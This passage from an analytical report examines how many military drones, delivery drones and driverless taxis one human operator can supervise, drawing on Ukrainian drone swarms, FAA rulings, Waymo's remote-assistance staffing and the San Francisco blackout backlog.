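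Shortening the manual stage would help with both problems. Some small attack drones have auto-capture, in which the pilot picks a target and software keeps the drone on it. If similar software cut the bomber pilot's work from 4 minutes per strike to 1, the limit would rise from 11 strikes an hour to 45. The pilot would then have less than a minute and a half per strike, including time to switch between drones, so most of the remaining work would be choosing the target.

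### Drones that need watching throughout the flight

A reconnaissance drone needs a person's attention for much more of its flight. Sine Engineering, a Ukrainian company, makes modules that let a Mavic, a small camera drone, fly to an observation point by itself, stay there for 30 to 40 minutes and return. The operator only turns the camera and can therefore run several of these drones, according to Euromaidan Press.

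One operator can fly several reconnaissance drones but may not be able to watch all their video. In the example above, a bomber needs the pilot for 4 minutes of a 54-minute flight, whereas a reconnaissance drone may be sending useful pictures for most of its time in the air. Staggering take-offs would help only a little, because long observation periods will usually overlap. The experienced operators whom Porat and colleagues tested already struggled when cameras showed three separate places.

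Sine Engineering's chief executive, Andrii Chulyk, estimates that reconnaissance accounts for 70 to 80 percent of the current need for autonomy. Chulyk sells autonomy modules, so the estimate isn't independent. If it is roughly right, most of the demand is for missions in which better autonomous flight soon stops increasing the number of drones one person can supervise.

Ukraine partly avoids overloading drone pilots with video by having other people watch it. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, describes Vezha, a Ukrainian system for streaming battlefield video and analysing it collectively. Recognition software called Avengers helps find targets in the video, and Vezha's users can pass them on to strike units. A pilot can run more drones when other people watch the video, but the army still needs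 enough viewers for all of it, as the US Air Force did when it gave one pilot several Predators.

### Strike groups that divide the attack among themselves

Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer takes over some of the decisions that the bomber pilot makes. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal (2025) reported on its use, and several other outlets repeated the details. The table compares Swarmer's groups with the cargo drones and bombers.

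| | Cargo drones | Lasar's Group bombers | Swarmer strike groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of drones | Not published | Up to 5 per pilot | Usually 3 per mission, sometimes up to 8 |
| What software settles | Routes and avoiding collisions | Routes | Which drone strikes first and when, and what to do if a battery runs low |
| What people decide or do | Choose the area and fly the last stage | Line up each strike | Choose the target or the area to attack |
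| What the published result counts | Deliveries | Drones assigned to a pilot | Drones sent and missions flown |

The usual mission uses one scout drone and two armed drones, according to dev.ua's *Ukraine is the first in the world to regularly use swarms*. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that some missions have used as many as eight drones and tests have reached 25. Swarmer also planned a test with 100. The 25 and the 100 belong with the other laboratory and exercise figures, since nobody has reported an attack on that scale.

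Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, told the podcast The Vertical Space that switching one operator between many drones, as with the cargo drones, is only micromanagement, not swarming. In a swarm, he said, people set a goal and the drones work out together how to reach it. A group that decides its own order of attack, like the groups in the OFFSET exercise, needs only one instruction. Its drones can arrive close together in time because none of them has to wait for the operator.

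Accounts of the same newspaper report differ on who finds the target. In dev.ua's version, the operator sets the target. In The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*, a person marks the area to be attacked. In Ukrainian News' *Ukraine uses dozens of drones controlled by artificial intelligence on front*, the scouting drone determines the target and plots a route for the other two. If a person names a particular bunker, the software automates only the timing and the division of work, but if it picks an object inside an area a person has marked, it also takes over a judgment task.

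Straight Arrow News quotes Kupriienko as saying, "You set the target and the drones do the rest," which favours the first version. The missions also included mine-laying and attacks on infrastructure, for which a person can usually choose the location before launch. The same unit attacked troops and vehicles, which are harder to target in advance because they may move before the drones arrive.

### Three people instead of nine

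According to dev.ua, Swarmer's software cut the crew for a usual three-drone mission from nine people to three, which still leaves one person per drone. If the same crew could send eight drones, there would be about 2.7 drones per person, but preparing eight drones for launch may take more people.

Sharing a pilot accounts for only two of the six people cut from the crew. Straight Arrow News says that each drone would otherwise need its own pilot, so one pilot replaced three. The other four people presumably did work such as planning or navigation that the software also reduced. An army that wants to know how much autonomy saves should count the whole crew, since counting only drones per pilot would have missed most of the saving here.

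More automation can also require more people. Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade, an uncrewed systems unit, told the defence outlet Oboronka that launching interceptor drones automatically from ground robots creates technical problems and needs extra staff, Euromaidan Press reports. The technicians needed for the launcher may offset any saving in pilots.

### What has changed since mid-2025

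In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. Drones with image recognition could lock onto a target, but a person had to identify it first, and the lock often failed. One Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle but hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer said that small attack drones had trouble following moving targets and that their cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away.

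The reports about Swarmer appeared three months later, but they described attacks over the previous year, so the company's drone groups were already flying when the Institute made its assessment. The two accounts are compatible, because one officer's unit had used the software more than a hundred times in a year, or about twice a week, which is regular use but hardly use at scale. Straight Arrow News gives a much larger figure of more than 10,000 missions for Swarmer's products, though some of those may not have been group attacks.

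By late 2026, units were regularly using software to fly bomber and cargo drones in groups. The software mainly handles the flying, while people still line up the bombs and fly the last stage of a delivery. On the ground, even driving is still difficult to automate, because cratered dirt roads are much harder for software than marked highways. The Ukrainian company DevDroid lets its robots cross short stretches without a radio link, and then the operator takes over again.

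Progress on finding targets is harder to establish. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, makes a module that scans the sky for Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. It detects them at twice the distance a human eye can and marks them for the pilot of an interceptor drone. The company's Maksym Savanevskyi predicted in August that Ukrainian makers would have fully automatic systems by the end of 2026. In April, RBC-Ukraine's *One operator, multiple drones* (2026) reported that interceptors that work in groups were still a plan, and that several companies hoped to let one pilot control several of them.

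Price may slow the automation of judgment even where it works. Chulyk estimates that an attack drone that can find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a piloted, night-capable drone with auto-capture. The autonomous drone is worth buying if it replaces three or four of the cheaper ones, or if pilots are scarcer than drones. Sine Engineering argues that one automated drone can replace up to ten simple ones in hard missions. Savanevskyi prefers to add auto-capture to cheap drones, which he says makes them two to four times more effective. Both companies have products to sell, and neither figure is supported by a published test.

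The most far-reaching claim in the Institute's assessment comes from a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert, who in May 2025 described a Russian drone that reportedly detects, classifies and selects targets by itself and strikes without human approval. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six. If the description is accurate, the operator's attention would hardly limit the number of drones, because nobody would have to make a decision during the attack. But the launch figures don't show how often the drones chose the right target, which an army would need to know to tell whether they can replace human judgment.

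Ukraine has made a similar claim about a larger "mother drone" that carries two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister at the time, said the system could find and strike targets autonomously. The Institute considered it unclear how autonomous both countries' mother drones really were, because they were still being tested on the battlefield.

### Trials and announcements outside Ukraine

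The US Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is at an earlier stage than the Ukrainian systems. The Department of War opened it to industry as a competition on 13 January 2026, according to Newsroom America. Companies were to develop and demonstrate software that works with vehicles from different makers and lets an operator give them tasks, manage them and understand what they are doing. The department wants to coordinate vehicles in several domains, such as air and sea.

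A common control program could save time that a better autopilot would not, because someone directing an aircraft and a boat would no longer have to switch between two sets of commands. The operator would still have to switch between two situations and understand what each vehicle is doing. Understanding this may be harder in a mixed fleet, where a delay that is normal for a boat could mean that an aircraft is in trouble.

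The department's November announcement gives neither a number of vehicles per operator nor a measurement of workload. Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps run the effort, said it is building capabilities that "cut operator workload", but he was describing an aim. The announcement also does not specify who identifies targets. The department says it will publish the results when the competition ends.

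The French company Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, which is meant to let drones work together under a single operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. The Israeli drone maker Aeronautics says it has demonstrated one person controlling several aircraft (Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*). Neither this demonstration nor the Air Force's half-hour flight with three Reapers shows how well an operator would cope with a real mission.

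Drake argues that the operator of such a group should set objectives and limits, approve attacks and give new tasks, while software handles the routine flying. In his example, one drone finds a target, another confirms it, a third strikes and a fourth jams the enemy or acts as a decoy. Four drones working on one target in this way may need only one approval, instead of the four they would need if each hunted separately.

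Drake recommends that armed forces judge these systems by operator workload, how quickly an operator can give a group a new task, and how quickly new vehicles can join the group. Buyers would also need a comparison of mission results across different fleet sizes, which the OFFSET exercise did not include.

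## Delivery drones and driverless taxis: what happens when judgment is rarely needed

Most military operators have to find a target, confirm one or line up a strike. Delivery drones and driverless taxis go where the customer asks. If judgment tasks set the limit once vehicles steer and navigate by themselves, one person should be able to supervise many more of these civil vehicles than the four or five attack drones in the simulator studies.

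Driverless taxis fit this prediction well. In February 2026, the taxi company Waymo had about 43 cars for each remote assistant on duty. Delivery drones fit it less well, since US regulators accepted a ratio of eight drones per pilot for the delivery company Wing in 2021. Waymo's figure is a staffing level and Wing's is a legal limit, so neither measures how many vehicles one operator can supervise.

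### Eight delivery drones per pilot

In its *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision*, dated 17 December 2021, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, considered Wing's request to raise the number of drones per pilot in Christiansburg, Virginia, from two to eight. It concluded that the change would do no significant environmental harm and had reasonable support.

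Wing wanted the higher ratio for periods of high demand and expected to make up to about 100 flights a day. If each flight lasted ten minutes and Wing spread them evenly over ten hours, an average of 1.7 drones would be in the air. A pilot would reach the limit of eight drones only at busy times, so even a good safety record would not show that one person can comfortably supervise that many for a whole shift.

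Wing's delivery drone pilots do almost no manual flying. Blanks's *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery* describes pilots in an office who oversee flights across whole service areas, sometimes in another state. They have no joystick or live camera feed. Software plans the routes, checks each drone's health and raises an alert if something is wrong, while the pilots watch the weather, other air traffic and the system as a whole. Staff near the launch site handle physical problems, such as moving a drone on its charging pad. Ukrainian cargo drones, by contrast, still need an operator to fly the last few minutes.

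A pilot who has 45 usable minutes an hour and supervises eight drones can give each one more than five minutes. That seems generous for a drone that needs no steering and sends no pictures, so the limit probably reflects the regulator's caution more than the limits of the pilot's attention. That caution is reasonable because a sudden storm could affect all eight drones at once.

Each US delivery company must have an air carrier certificate, plus an exemption or waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight, according to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*. By October 2025, the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration had proposed a general rule for such flights. Nagle (2025), in *A rule for the future*, welcomed the proposal on Wing's behalf because it would shift responsibility from the individual pilot to the organization behind the automated system. That could affect how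 many drones one pilot supervises, since a pilot who is personally responsible for every flight has a reason to watch each one.

The FAA was still granting permissions individually in 2026. According to the Federal Register (2026) of 1 April, the agency had to grant regulatory relief for some drone operations because the existing requirements suited traditional aircraft with people aboard. A waiver it issued that year lets one pilot fly several small drones out of sight. Under the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver*, the delivery company Zipline may also have one pilot fly more than one drone at a time.

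### The evidence behind a higher limit

The FAA had little research on which to base a general limit. It sponsored project A26 at ASSURE, its university research alliance, to find out what one person needs to supervise several drones safely. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) reviews about 100 papers. The groups in these studies ranged from 2 to 20 vehicles, and most missions involved surveillance or searching for targets. None of the studies flew real vehicles in missions like those companies plan. Most participants had no drone certificate or other aviation experience, and few studies measured safety directly, for example by counting collisions or lost aircraft.

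The project then modeled two kinds of work. In one, a person in an office supervises up to 100 delivery drones, each on its own errand. In the other, a person outdoors in difficult terrain supervises up to 11 drones that coordinate to light controlled fires along a ridge. The delivery model included 38 unexpected events and ten distractions. The supervisors in both models were simulated by computer. In September 2021, the team expanded the modeling and dropped a planned simulation with human participants. The delivery scenario's 100 drones are five times the largest group in the reviewed studies, and nobody has shown that a person can safely supervise that many.

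Wing's figure of eight drones per pilot is within the practical range of 5 to 10 from the FleetScape simulation, the closest comparison with real pilots. A delivery pilot might manage more, because the FleetScape pilots sometimes had to fly by hand.

### Seventy people for 3,000 taxis

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked makers of driverless vehicles how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can advise a truck but cannot steer, brake or accelerate it. If nobody answers a request, the truck makes a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway.

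Waymo's reply describes a similar division of work. A car contacts an agent when it encounters an ambiguous situation. The agent might check whether the cabin is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. Agents usually answer within seconds, then return to a shared pool to take the next request from any car. The car can reject the advice, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the situation itself before an answer arrives.

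Waymo's cars alert an agent when they need help, and no agent watches a particular car or group of cars. Unlike the operators in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the agents don't have to notice which vehicle needs attention, so they spend almost no time checking on cars that are driving without problems.

As of 17 February, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent, though fewer were moving because some would have been parked or charging.

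Counting trips avoids this problem. The cars made more than 400,000 trips a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so each hour of an agent's time covered about 34 trips. With 45 usable minutes in the hour, an agent could spend at most about 80 seconds on the average trip. The 70 agents do not include the mechanics and depot staff who keep the cars running, so the ratio overstates the saving in total staff.

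The ratio may have changed since February. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 rides in September in California alone, or about 357,000 a week. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that software improvements had reduced requests per mile and that it would adjust its staffing accordingly, but it did not disclose how often its cars request help. Markey's office (2026) criticized the whole industry for not being open about remote assistance. Without the request rate, nobody outside the company can tell whether 43 cars per agent is close to the limit or far below it.

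The taxis support the idea that the need for judgment limits how many vehicles one person can supervise, provided we count only the judgments the software leaves to people. City driving requires constant judgments, such as whether a pedestrian is about to cross, but Waymo can have so many cars per agent because its software makes nearly all of them. The software passes few judgments to agents on average, but these requests arrive unevenly.

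### When hundreds of cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the resulting delays added to congestion.

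Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Signals began failing around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above usual and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood at intersections while waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including stops in ordinary traffic jams. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. After the others, people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since there were only 829 cars.

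The basic formula for operator capacity cannot predict such a failure because it ignores timing. Suppose each car normally requests help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. An agent's 43 cars then create about 21 minutes of work an hour, so across the fleet an average of 25 of the 70 agents would be busy at any moment. If the requests were independent, more than 35 agents would rarely be busy at once, and the pool would practically never run out of free agents.

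A power cut causes cars to request help at the same time and for the same reason. Dividing 829 cars among 70 agents gives about 12 each, although the 829 may not all have been in the area at once. The table shows what happens if those 12 cars request help more often while the agent's other 31 request it at their usual rate.

| Situation | Requests from the 12 cars (per hour) | Requests from the other 31 (per hour) | Agent's work (minutes per hour) |
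|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 12 | 31 | 21.5 |
| The 12 cars ask every 10 minutes | 72 | 31 | 51.5 |
| The 12 cars ask every 5 minutes | 144 | 31 | 87.5 |

The second row already exceeds the 45 usable minutes, and the third exceeds the hour. Even one burst of requests causes delays. If all 12 cars request help at the same moment, the agent needs only six minutes to answer them all, but the last car waits five and a half minutes for its turn, and eight of the 12 wait at least two minutes.

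These request rates are invented, but the published figures also suggest that the timing of requests mattered more than their total number. If each of 7,000 dark signals had prompted a 30-second question, answering them would have taken about 58 hours. Seventy agents with 45 usable minutes each can do 52 hours of work in an hour, so they could easily have handled the questions over an afternoon and evening. Some questions may have taken longer, however, and Waymo has not disclosed how many agents were on duty that night. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, SFCTA reports.

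The backlog also did more harm than slow answers usually do. After most requests, a car keeps driving and often no longer needs the advice when it arrives. At the dark signals, however, some cars waited for approval, which amounts to management by consent. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. They did little harm then, but with hundreds of cars in a blackout, each unanswered request could leave a car blocking a street.

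The delays also affected people trying to reach the company. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes 31 calls from emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline, lasting more than two and a half hours in total. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Stopping new rides evidently did not clear the streets at once, because cars already out still had to park or return to their depots.

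### Fewer questions or more people

Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as blacked out. Cars there have more information about why the signals are dark and request confirmation less often. One decision about a district can then replace hundreds about individual intersections, much as one order to a group of drones replaces separate orders to each one. The company also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so staff can respond sooner.

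These changes deal with power cuts, but other events could also cause many cars to request help at once. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that as Waymo expanded to 15 US cities, its cars kept meeting unexpected situations they had no script for. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could also damage roads and phone networks, so marking a region on a map might not be enough.

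Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo in May for its procedures for protecting riders during disruptions, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Waymo described its incident teams and how it communicates with riders, and on 14 August the staff approved its expansion to more of the state. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the power cut, but the staff replied that the Department of Motor Vehicles was responsible for the safety of the cars on public roads. The approval therefore doesn't show how many simultaneous requests Waymo can now handle.

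Waymo could also put more agents on duty. In the table's worst case, it would need about 136 instead of 70 to keep each agent's work within 45 minutes an hour. On an ordinary day, each of the 136 would have about 11 minutes of work an hour.

### Too little to do

People with so little to do may stop paying attention. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) tested this with a simulated network of different kinds of uncrewed vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. An automated planner did much of the work, and Hart designed the long mission to be boring. The experiment measured how much of the time participants were busy and whether their attention was directed, divided or distracted.

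Participants were distracted most of the time, and their directed attention declined from hour to hour. They also kept themselves busier than the mission required. Although Hart varied the amount of necessary work, people tended to stay busy for a similar share of the time. A supervisor who looks busy may therefore be doing unnecessary work.

Some of Hart's participants did better than people in an earlier study with a moderate workload, and others did worse. Those who directed more attention to the mission performed better, especially at tracking. Busier participants were better at searching for and destroying targets, but they hindered the automation's tracking. The best performers coped with boredom by concentrating intensely or by switching their attention in ways that kept them engaged. Participants with more video game experience were worse at destroying hostile targets, although experienced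 players had done better in the busier replanning experiment. The people a company selects for busy shifts may therefore not be the best ones for quiet shifts.

The risk of boredom also depends on how a person learns about a problem. Wing's pilots, who watch a system that seldom needs them, resemble Hart's participants more than Waymo's agents do. An agent can be idle between requests without missing anything, as long as the next request gets the agent's attention, but a pilot who is supposed to notice bad weather or another aircraft can miss it while distracted. A few more drones might even help such a pilot by providing enough work to stay alert, though Hart's experiment did not test that.

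Giving reserve agents other work would avoid paying them to sit idle, much as the planned Predator station would have relied on an on-call pilot. But the reserves would have to start quickly. In San Francisco, less than an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service.
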